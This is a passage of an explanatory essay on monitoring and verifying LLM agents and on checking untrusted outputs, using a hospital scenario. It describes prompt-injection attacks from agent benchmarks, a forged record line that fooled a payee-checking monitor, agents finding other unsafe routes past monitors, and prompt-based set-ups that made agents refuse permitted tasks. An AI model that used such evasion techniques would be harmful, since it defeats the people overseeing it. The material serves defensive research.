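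Bauer and colleagues also show how to build a monitor automatically from such a formula. The monitor reports true or false at the earliest event that determines the result. It is usually small. For almost all the formulas they tried from a published collection of real specifications, it had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

A monitor can never confirm that the deletion rule holds while the agent is running, because the agent's next action might be an unapproved deletion, so the verdict on chain 395 was, strictly speaking, inconclusive.

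Some rules can't come out false either. An example is "every request is eventually answered":

> □ (request → ◇ answer)

where ◇ means "now or at some later point". Suppose the trace so far is request, answer, request. If an answer comes next and nobody asks anything again, the system has kept the rule. If no answer ever comes, it has broken the rule. Both endings remain possible after any finite trace, however long. Even when every request so far has an answer, a new one could arrive and wait forever. The verdict is therefore inconclusive after every event, and a monitor for this rule would never report anything.

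A rule is monitorable after a given trace if a monitor could still reach a verdict of true or false. According to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020), a wide range of formulas are not monitorable because, like the request rule, they remain undetermined after every trace.

The usual remedy is to add a deadline. A monitor can show that "Every request is answered within 60 seconds" is false, because once a request has gone 60 seconds without an answer, nothing that happens later can fix the violation. The monitor still can't show that the statement is true, but the hospital probably wanted an alarm for late answers anyway.

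*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that treats the end of an agent's session as the deadline for required actions. If a rule requires a confirmation after each refund, ContrAgent treats a missing confirmation as pending during the session. When the session is about to end, it prompts the agent to send the confirmation, and it records a failure if the agent still doesn't.

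### What a monitor can prevent

A monitor that stops the agent before a forbidden action is more useful than one that reports the action afterwards. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which policies a program can enforce if it can only watch another program's steps and halt it.

1. The monitor sees one run, so the policy must judge each run on its own, without reference to other runs.
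2. The monitor can't know what comes next, and the program might stop at any moment. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor can't let it continue in the hope that later steps will put it right.
3. The monitor can reject a run only after a finite number of steps, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable at some definite point.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which informally require that some "bad thing" never happens. One example is "no deletion without approval". Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. Its monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and halts the program if a send occurs in the second. "Every request is eventually answered" is not a safety property, so no monitor of this kind can enforce it.

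The converse is false because such a monitor can't enforce some safety properties. The 60-second deadline is a safety property, but halting a slow program doesn't get the request answered, and no monitor can stop time from passing.

Later work introduced a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. Suppose the rule is that every letter to a family doctor must have a copy in the patient's record. Once the agent sends a letter, the run breaks the rule until the agent files the copy, so a monitor that can only halt the run would have to forbid the letter. An edit automaton can hold the letter until the agent files the copy and then release both, or it can file the copy itself. Edit automata can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties. However, they need real control over the actions, and the agent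 must be able to continue working while its letter is held.

Edit automata still check only one run, which isn't enough for rules about leaking information. Suppose the agent books appointments and must not reveal who has HIV. It books a patient with HIV into room 4. If it would have chosen room 2 for the same patient without the diagnosis, anyone who knows this can infer the diagnosis from the room number. The leak therefore depends on what the agent would have done in another run, with different notes.

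Non-leakage means that if two runs differ only in the secret, outsiders see the same thing in both. A monitor that watches only one run cannot make this comparison. Schneider notes that monitors sold as preventing leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless behaviour. For example, a hospital could forbid its booking agent to open a patient's diagnosis. This would prevent the agent from leaking it, but the agent could no longer book the patient into the right clinic.

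Even for an ordinary safety property, a monitor prevents harm only if the surrounding software enforces its decisions. According to Ferrando, every action must pass through a point where the monitor can hold it, and the software must check and release actions one at a time and block any that are rejected. If the monitor crashes or times out, the action must stay blocked. An agent that can also reach the email server through a script that bypasses the monitor isn't under control, even if the monitor works perfectly.

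Ferrando also separates attempts from effects. If the agent tries an unapproved deletion and the monitor blocks it, the attempt belongs in the audit log, but the file still exists. A monitor that treats the attempt as a permanent violation will then block everything the agent does for the rest of the session, including deletions that a doctor has approved.

### Rule languages for agents

Most products that restrict agents use simpler rules. In AgentSpec, a rule language that Xiao and colleagues and Ferrando both discuss, each rule combines a trigger, a condition and a response. A hospital rule in this style might have the trigger "the agent calls the email tool", the condition "the address is outside the health service" and the response "stop and ask the user". Such rules are easy to read and work well when one call is enough to show the problem.

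These rules work less well when a violation depends on earlier calls, because most of them check only the current call and perhaps a flag that an earlier call set. AgentSpec has some rules that take history into account, and a programmer could add more by hand. Temporal logic includes the history in the rule itself, so one general-purpose monitor can check any rule without new code for each application.

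ContrAgent is a good test of what this achieves when the rules are clear. Xiao and colleagues used seven customer-service settings in which an agent must follow a written procedure, with 40 tasks in each. They measured how often the agent completed tasks that the procedure allows, and how often it correctly refused tasks that the procedure forbids:

| Set-up | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks refused |
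|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model both made the agent far too cautious, while ContrAgent barely reduced the number of completed tasks and added 0.135 seconds per task. With a weaker model, the prompt's refusal rate fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. The benchmark suits the method unusually well because it supplies each procedure in a structured form that translates directly into rules.

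In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. They found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. In a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes to the same goal. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax.

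It is hard to say which result is more typical. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, meaning new studies would probably produce very different figures. Each of those seven claims rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules and tested them on attacks that other researchers had already recorded. Each rule had the form "no risky action without earlier approval". The risky actions were deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. The monitor only read the logs, and no agent ran during the study.

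On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of 483 chains, or 71.8%. Most of the chains they missed ended in an action that none of the five rules covers, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar.

STAC contains only attacks, so it can't show how often the rules raise false alarms. For that, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while attackers hide instructions in emails and other material it reads. They took the recorded runs of GPT-4o with no defence, which included 1,931 successful attacks and 123 runs with no attack:

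| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The banking results look excellent except for the last column, which shows that the rules flagged 19 of the 24 ordinary runs. The rules flagged these runs because the customer had asked to move money, which is also what the attacker wants to do.

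A false-alarm rate of 29.3% would be very hard to manage. Suppose the hospital's agent handled 1,000 tasks, one of which was a successful attack, and the rules performed as they did on AgentDojo. They would have a 70% chance of flagging the attack, but they would also flag about 293 harmless tasks. Only about one alarm in 420 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to choose runs for human review rather than to block actions, but after 400 false alarms, staff might not review the next one carefully.

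In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In 17.7%, a rule first fired at that call, which is soon enough if the monitor can hold the action. In the rest, no rule fired.

### What the trace has to contain

The five rules did badly on benign runs mainly because the logs lacked information the rules needed. A rule that requires earlier approval can distinguish a legitimate transfer from a theft only if the log contains approvals, and AgentDojo's logs contain none in 6,899 runs. Each run has a single user message, which states the task, so the user has no chance to approve anything later. "No transfer without earlier approval" therefore amounted to "no transfer", and a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same results.

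In STAC, where users do speak more than once, only 3 of 483 chains contain an approval in the user's words before the harmful step. Approvals aren't this rare in all agent logs. In τ-bench, a collection of 1,980 customer-service conversations in which the agent has to ask before it changes anything, the user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of conversations. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show whether the rules would catch them.

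Where the logs contained more, better rules were possible. For banking, the researchers replaced the approval rule with one about the payee:

> transfer(p) ∧ ¬♦ known_payee(p)

A rule of this kind flags a transfer only if the account has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the customer's earlier records. In a typical attack, an email tells the agent to "pay the March difference" to an account that appears only in that email. A legitimate supplier's invoice asks for payment to an account the customer has used before. Both runs make the same three calls in the same order, and they differ only in whether the account number appears in the earlier records.

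Replacing the general rule on transfers with the payee rule cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of benign runs, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 benign runs, so false alarms fell from 11 to 6. But the improvement held in other models' recordings, where the payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 benign banking runs.

Attackers can also exploit the payee rule, because they can write some of the text that the monitor reads. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, formatted like an entry in the account records and naming the attacker's account. The monitor then treated the account as known in 94% of 403 banking attacks. A similar trick worked in 99% of 203 attacks that sent email to outsiders. Putting the same account number in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the monitor checked for the format of a record.

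They fixed this by counting a payee as known only if it appears in the reply to a lookup the agent itself made. The trick then failed every time, with no change in detection or false alarms. On logs without planted lines, the original and repaired rules gave identical results, so a test without an attacker would not have shown which was better. The repair doesn't help if the attacker can forge the lookup or has taken over the tool that answers it.

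Approvals can also get attached to the wrong task. Ferrando tested a rule that the agent may send an incident report only after approval for that same incident. With full information, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the events, the monitor accepted approval for incident A as approval for a report on incident B. When the monitor received events from only one of the two systems, it did not receive the approvals and blocked both safe reports.

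Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the data, an identifier for the approval, and the state before and after the action. None of the three attack collections they examined records real times, so they wrote their own logs to show how a monitor could use them. They tested a rule that data may leave only within 24 hours of consent, and the monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. This shows that the monitor can apply such a rule, but it doesn't measure how often the rule would catch real violations.

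The hospital is better placed than benchmark writers because it decides what its software logs. It could record a doctor's approval with their login, the time and the exact document, which would greatly reduce most of these problems.

### Agents hijacked with valid credentials

A planted instruction is most dangerous in an agent that already has the access needed to do harm. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call such an agent a hijacked authorized agent. They study supercomputers, where research groups share storage and an agent inherits all of its user's access. An attacker hides an instruction in a data file, which the agent reads and follows. The login is genuine, the file permissions allow the access, and the stolen data leaves through the agent's encrypted connection to its language model, which the network has to allow.

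The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile when its job starts. The profile lists the files the agent may read, the servers it may contact and the tools it may run, and limits how much data it may send. A small program in the operating system's kernel records the agent's file access, network connections and program launches. Once a second, AEGIS signs this record and a central verifier compares it with the profile. The verifier also checks activity across agents, so it detects when one agent leaves a file in a shared folder and another picks it up. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its access to files, suspend it, or end it and cancel its credentials.

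Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four kinds of attack: a poisoned file in shared storage, a planted file in a temporary folder shared by several users, a compromised tool, and two agents smuggling data together. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. It checks once a second, and the attacks began midway between checks, so detection took about half a second. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That is far less than a genome, but 519 bytes can hold a password or one patient's name and diagnosis.

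The researchers compared AEGIS with simpler defences on the same four recorded attacks. A network filter, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two, and a tool that tracked each agent's usual behaviour separately caught none. When the researchers removed parts of AEGIS one at a time, it missed the two agents working together without its comparison across agents, and missed the compromised tool without its list of known malicious instructions, which is optional and off by default. A policy that checked only file paths caught none of the four attacks.

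AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions across six workflows, some of them deliberately close to the limits in the profile. Even if each action counts as an independent trial, so small a sample rules out only false-alarm rates above about 7%, and a busy agent might perform 42 actions in a few minutes. The same researchers also designed the attacks, the harmless workflows and the profiles. None of the tests covered an attacker who had studied a profile and was trying to stay inside it.

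AEGIS detects an attack after its first step rather than preventing it, and it depends on a sound kernel and job scheduler. Li and colleagues say the main limitation is the profile. If the profile lets the hospital's agent read every patient's record and send 10 MB a day to the model's provider, an attacker can take 10 MB of records a day without violating the profile.

### Who writes the specification

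The hospital's committee writes its rules in English, but the monitor needs a formula, so someone has to translate them. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. A wrong translation can still be valid logic, in which case the monitor will enforce a rule that nobody wanted, and its reports will look as authoritative as if the translation were right.

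Xiao and colleagues let a language model draft the formulas but restrict it to a fixed vocabulary of tests, such as "the agent called this tool" or "this amount is below that limit". Their software then translates each formula back into English for a person to review, and checks whether any formulas contradict each other. This would suit the committee, whose members could compare the English version with what they had meant. AEGIS can also have a language model infer a profile from a task description, although Li and colleagues say that a person still has to review the result when the stakes are high.

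Errors also occur in the step that turns tool names into events. Kekatos and colleagues had a correct formula, but they first listed "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. It also matched the last three letters of "Slack", so each time an agent invited a user to Slack or removed one, the monitor recorded an approval and ignored every risky action that followed. Correcting this raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

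Some rules can't be expressed as a formula about tool calls. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuation flights, under a rule that aircraft with the protective medical marking may carry only medical loads. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft over. Each call is acceptable by itself. The cargo field still reads "cargo", and only a note mentions ammunition. To stop the flight, a monitor needs a record of the marking, the location of the front line and a way to judge what the free-text note means.

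Xiao and colleagues found the same limit on AgentDojo. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some of these put the attacker's message in the agent's reply, and others only distracted the agent from its work.

When a specification omits a case, the monitor reports nothing, just as it does when the agent behaves well. Suppose the committee forbids deletion without approval, and the agent overwrites a draft with a blank page. The draft is gone, but the monitor records no violation because no tool with "delete" in its name has run. The committee could add a rule about overwriting, but it would then have to think of renaming, moving, and changing the permissions so that nobody can open the file.

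The specification could instead list what the agent may do and block everything else, as AEGIS does. If the list leaves out a permission the agent needs, legitimate work stops, and the committee soon hears from a doctor who can't file a summary. But doctors complain only about missing permissions, so the list will tend to become too permissive as people extend it in response.

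## Checking an output without trusting its producer

A monitor can stop the hospital's agent from sending a summary to a stranger, but it can't determine whether the summary is right. For some outputs, anyone can check whether they are right without knowing what produced them. For example, anyone given the prime factors of a 600-digit number can multiply them and compare the result with the original number. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* uses factoring as its example of a problem that experts believe is hard to solve but easy to check, and online encryption depends on this difference in difficulty.

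Factoring suits this kind of check because the requirement is exact and checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. When both conditions hold, a content check can replace the producer check, at least where correctness is the only concern.

### Checking a product with coin flips

The client that checked a server's multiplication with the secret numbers 3 and 2 was using an idea that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. His test covers the product of two whole tables of numbers. A server claims that A × B = C. The client fills a list, r, with zeros and ones by flipping coins, then checks whether

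> A × (B × r) = C × r

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
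| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes at most half the time, for tables of any size. If an entry is wrong, the lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position for that entry's column. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both lists in a pair. After *k* rounds with fresh coin flips, the chance that a wrong product has passed every time is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a million after twenty rounds.

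Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, while checking the result with 20 rounds of Freivalds' test takes about 6 billion steps. Faster ways of multiplying narrow this gap but can't close it. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the work of multiplying two *n* × *n* tables grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 2.25. The work in each round of Freivalds' test grows only as *n*².

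Unlike the failure rate from the hospital's trial, the error bound holds for every wrong table, including one a cheater designed, as long as the server sends its answer before the client flips the coins.

### Answers that come with a witness

Some programs make checking easier by returning evidence along with the answer. Computer scientists call these programs certifying algorithms and the evidence a witness. Suppose the hospital wants to split its staff into two teams and must keep certain pairs, such as couples with small children, on different teams. In mathematical terms, the people are the points of a graph, the forbidden pairs are its lines, and the question is whether the graph is bipartite.

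If the program answers "yes", it returns the two teams, and a manager can check that every forbidden pair is split. If it answers "no", it returns an odd cycle, such as five people who each can't work with the next, with the last also unable to work with the first. Going round the circle, the teams would have to alternate red, blue, red, blue, red, which puts the fifth person on the first person's team. The manager needs to check only these five pairs to confirm that no split exists. Even a faulty program can't return a valid witness for a wrong answer, though it might fail to return a witness at all.

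Many yes-or-no questions have a short witness for only one of the answers. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long, which anyone could check by adding up the distances. Showing that no shorter route existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine. But by June 2003, the researchers had proved that every route must be at least 855,528 units long, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units longer than the shortest. The article recommends that planning systems report such a bound with every answer, which seems sensible, since a delivery company rarely needs the perfect route.

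Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan found a way to check some answers that have no known short witness. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), they define a program checker, which tests one answer from an untrusted program by running the program on further inputs. One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Suppose the program outputs "different". The checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles the names, and uses the program to test whether the result matches the first network. If the networks differ, a correct program always gets this right. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so each round has an even chance of exposing the program's error.

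A pass applies only to that one answer, and the program might still be wrong about the next pair of networks.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

George Necula applied the same approach to software from strangers in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). An operating system may need to run somebody else's small program in its kernel, where a bad memory access could crash the machine. It could trust the author's signature, or check every memory access as the program runs, which is slow. Necula gave most of the work to the author:

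1. The consumer, meaning whoever will run the program, publishes a safety policy. For example, the program may read only the memory assigned to it.
2. The author sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The consumer's software reads the program and works out the exact formula that must be true for the program to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula. The program can then run at full speed without a monitor.

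The consumer doesn't need to know who wrote the program. If somebody alters it on the way, the formula usually changes and the proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered program is safe too, although it may no longer do anything useful. A hash check would reject the altered program whether or not it was safe.

### Proofs that no human has to check

The strongest example of accepting an output from an untrusted producer now comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 table, each adds up more than six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In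 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, which is written VP ≠ VNP.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the exact results. In Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed for an *n* × *n* permanent is at least

> exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*ᵏ, equals exp(k × log n), so a power of log n greater than 1 eventually outgrows them all.

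Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a proof checker. Mathematicians skip steps they consider obvious, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every step. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. Anthropic's proof also passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz. Aaronson considers this kind of check well beyond what a journal would normally require.

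An internal research model wrote Anthropic's proof. Outsiders can't send the model test questions or rerun it, but they don't need to do either to check the proof, because the result would be the same if a student had written it. According to Anthropic's notes, as quoted by NDTV, no human mathematician had checked the proof.

Some proofs are too long for anyone to check by hand. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November, is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit organisation behind Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

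Checking a proof at this scale still takes a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a review, requested by Anthropic, of the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The reviewer's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Checking the proof still took far less work than finding it, which occupied a team of AI agents for eleven days.

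Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. Friedman believes such results but doesn't claim to know they are true without having studied them. This is a fair point about understanding, but anyone with a big enough computer can rerun Lean's check, and a reader can't do that with a company's word or a referee's. Checkers do have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used one in Lean, since patched, to get a fake proof accepted.

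### Reading the statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk".

Xena gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem is roughly the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The claim becomes false when stated in Lean for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

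That mistake does little damage, since nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. If the typist had excluded zero but also required a and b to be equal, the result would be true, a few lines would prove it, and Lean would accept the proof. Similarly, a formal statement of Valiant's conjecture has to exclude number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same in those systems, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

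How much a person has to read depends on the statement, not the length of the proof. For Fermat, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only Lean code written by humans was the one-line goal. A mathematician can check that line in a minute and ignore the 13 million others. More modern theorems need far more reading, because somebody has to define every term. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's trusted library. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions that matter for it are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. The author thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the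 theorem, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with accompanying Lean theorems. In around 38 of these, the Lean code doesn't state the main result. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its Lean file proves Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had verified the main result.

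Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, success may give no confidence in the written proof, because the AI can change the meaning until the code compiles. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice. If the formal statement is the right one, the Lean proof establishes it regardless of the argument in OpenAI's paper, so the mismatch matters mainly to people who want to learn from that paper or build on its argument.

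The practical remedy is for the person who needs the result to write the statement. Lean has a tool for this called Comparator. Its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes two files. You write the first, which states the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. Somebody you don't trust supplies the second, which contains the same theorem and a proof. Comparator checks that the proof is for your theorem and relies only on axioms you allow. Necula's consumer kept control of the safety policy in much the same way.

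### Counting paper instead of certifying machines

Gambling regulators approve a slot machine's program and keep checking that the machine still runs it. Election officials could protect voting machines the same way, but then an election's result would depend on thousands of computers running exactly the right code all day. Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a different goal in 2006, called software independence. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the election's outcome.

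A touchscreen machine that keeps only electronic totals fails this test. Paper ballots counted by a scanner can pass it, since people can count the paper again. The scanner's software may still be wrong or tampered with, but the ballots preserve the evidence of the mistake. Someone has to check them, though, and a full hand count of every election would be slow and expensive.

A risk-limiting audit gets by with a random sample where it can. Officials first choose a risk limit, which is the largest acceptable chance that the audit will confirm a wrong outcome. Suppose the limit is 5% and the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 60% to 40% among 100,000 ballots. One standard method, BRAVO, works like this:

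1. Start with the number 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random and read it. If it is for Alice, multiply the number by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. If it is for Bob, multiply by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.
3. If the number reaches 1 / 0.05 = 20, stop and confirm the result. Otherwise draw another ballot.
4. If the number hasn't reached 20 after a great many draws, count all the paper by hand and use that result.

If the report is accurate, a sample of 150 ballots would typically have about 90 for Alice and 60 for Bob. The number is then 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5, and the audit ends after 150 of the 100,000 ballots.

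Suppose the machines were wrong and the vote was really a tie. Each ballot is then equally likely to multiply the number by 1.2 or by 0.8, which averages out at 1. A number that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If Bob won, the chance is lower still. The officials don't have to know why the machines were wrong, or even which machines they were.

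Closer elections require auditors to check more ballots. The same audit takes about 610 ballots on average when the vote splits 55% to 45%, and about 15,000 when it splits 51% to 49%. When the margin is a few dozen votes, officials might as well count every ballot.

The audit depends on the paper ballots being complete and correct. If somebody removed a box of ballots, or if a machine printed the wrong name and the voter didn't look, the audit would confirm the wrong winner. The choice of ballots must also be unpredictable, just as the coin flips in Freivalds' check must be hidden from the server in advance. Colorado's officials roll dice in public to get their random numbers.

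### The parts of a factual claim that a program can check

Unlike an election total, a discharge summary has no single correct version. The committee could write an exact rule that every dose in the summary must match the notes, and a short program could check it. But the committee couldn't write down everything that makes a summary good. A summary could get every dose right and still mention a suspected tumour only in its last line. Advice has the same problem. Forecasts are hard to check for a different reason. If the model gives a patient a 70% chance of returning within a month, neither outcome shows that the forecast was wrong. The hospital could check whether about 700 of 1,000 such patients came back, but only after the doctors had acted on all 1,000 forecasts.

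Factual claims fall somewhere in between. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works relevant to checking facts with formal methods. Only 30 of them applied such a method directly to the problem, and another 57 described techniques from other fields that might transfer. The survey suggests the following division of labour:

| Part of a claim | What a program can check | What it can't settle |
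|---|---|---|
| Who held an office, and when | Whether recorded facts and rules imply it | Whether it is false when no record supports it |
| What kind of thing something is | Whether the claim contradicts recorded definitions, such as a town listed as a person | Whether the records are right |
| Amounts and comparisons | Whether the arithmetic holds for given data | Which data the speaker meant |
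| The step from evidence to conclusion | Whether the conclusion follows logically | Whether the search missed evidence against it |

Arithmetic checks work best. VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with companies' filed figures, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the other systems tested accepted between 6 and 92 of them.

Even a numerical claim has to be made exact before a program can check it. Suppose a statistics office publishes inflation rates of 9.1% for the first quarter and 6.0% for the third, then revises the first figure to 8.9%. The claim "inflation fell by more than three points between the first and third quarters" is true of the original figures, which show a fall of 3.1 points, but false of the revised ones, which show a fall of 2.9 points. Somebody has to decide which figures to use, as well as which country and which measure of inflation. Kekatos and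 colleagues found no generally adopted language for recording such choices.

This is the statement problem again, but the claims are written in looser language. If a program mistranslates a claim without any warning, the solver's result will be correct for a different claim. The survey calls this a "confidently wrong certificate". Kekatos and colleagues consider it worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. They found a study that measures the problem in legal reasoning but none for fact-checking, so nobody knows how common it is in fact-checking.

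### True statements that mislead or do harm

A correct translation doesn't protect readers from a claim that is true but misleading. "The nurses recorded no fever" is true even if nobody took the patient's temperature. The sentence follows from the chart, so a logical check will pass it, but most readers will conclude that the patient had no fever. The survey credits Chan and colleagues with this objection and accepts it as a limit on formal methods.

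In other cases, the harm comes entirely from how somebody uses the material. Kekatos and colleagues list a genuine photograph presented as a picture of another event, a real quotation without its qualifying sentence, and an accurate statistic applied to the wrong population. Checking the photograph alone can't detect the lie, because nobody has altered it. They suggest that a specification would have to cover the material, the claim and the context together, which current tools for certifying such systems don't do.

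The hospital could face the same problem with its summaries. An accurate summary is useful to the family doctor but harmful if the patient's employer gets it. An accurate answer about the lethal dose of a drug helps a nurse prevent an accident, but could help someone else cause a death. Any check that uses only the text must give the same result whoever receives it. A monitor could check the recipient's address, but not what the recipient plans to do.

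### Judges with error rates

Developers use learned judges to check qualities that nobody can specify exactly, such as completeness. These are models that score an output, usually after their developers have compared the scores with human grades. A judge could detect the tumour in the last line, but it could also miss it, as the attested filter Llama Guard missed many unsafe items. Its verdict comes without proof.

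Repeating a judge's check helps much less than repeating Freivalds' test. Each round of Freivalds' test uses new coin flips, so 20 rounds reduce the chance of a mistake to almost nothing. A judge that misses an allergy because it misreads a ward's abbreviation will probably misread it every time. A different judge may help, unless it learned from similar text and has the same gap. A judge's error rate describes only the outputs it was tested on, whereas Freivalds' bound also covers outputs designed to pass.

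An error rate can still come with a guarantee of a kind. Kekatos and colleagues point to conformal methods, which let a system decline to answer when it is unsure and limit how often it is wrong otherwise. In a simple version for the hospital, doctors would grade 999 old drafts as good or bad, and the judge would score the same drafts. The committee would then set the passing score so that no more than 9 of the 999 were bad drafts that passed. The chance that the next draft is bad and passes is then at most

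> (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 1%

This holds even for a poor judge, which will need a higher passing score and so send more drafts back to the doctors. But it holds only if the next draft is statistically like the old ones, meaning that their order wouldn't matter, and a new ward, a new drug or a new version of the model can break that condition. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the doctors would also have to grade at least 9,999 drafts, and no bad draft among them could pass.

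## When the checker is itself software

The hospital now relies on several programs to do its checking. One compares attestation evidence with the committee's manifest, another applies the rule about deletions, and a judge scores the drafts. Any of them could be wrong or altered, just like the software they check. The hospital could add another program to check them, but that program would need a checker too.

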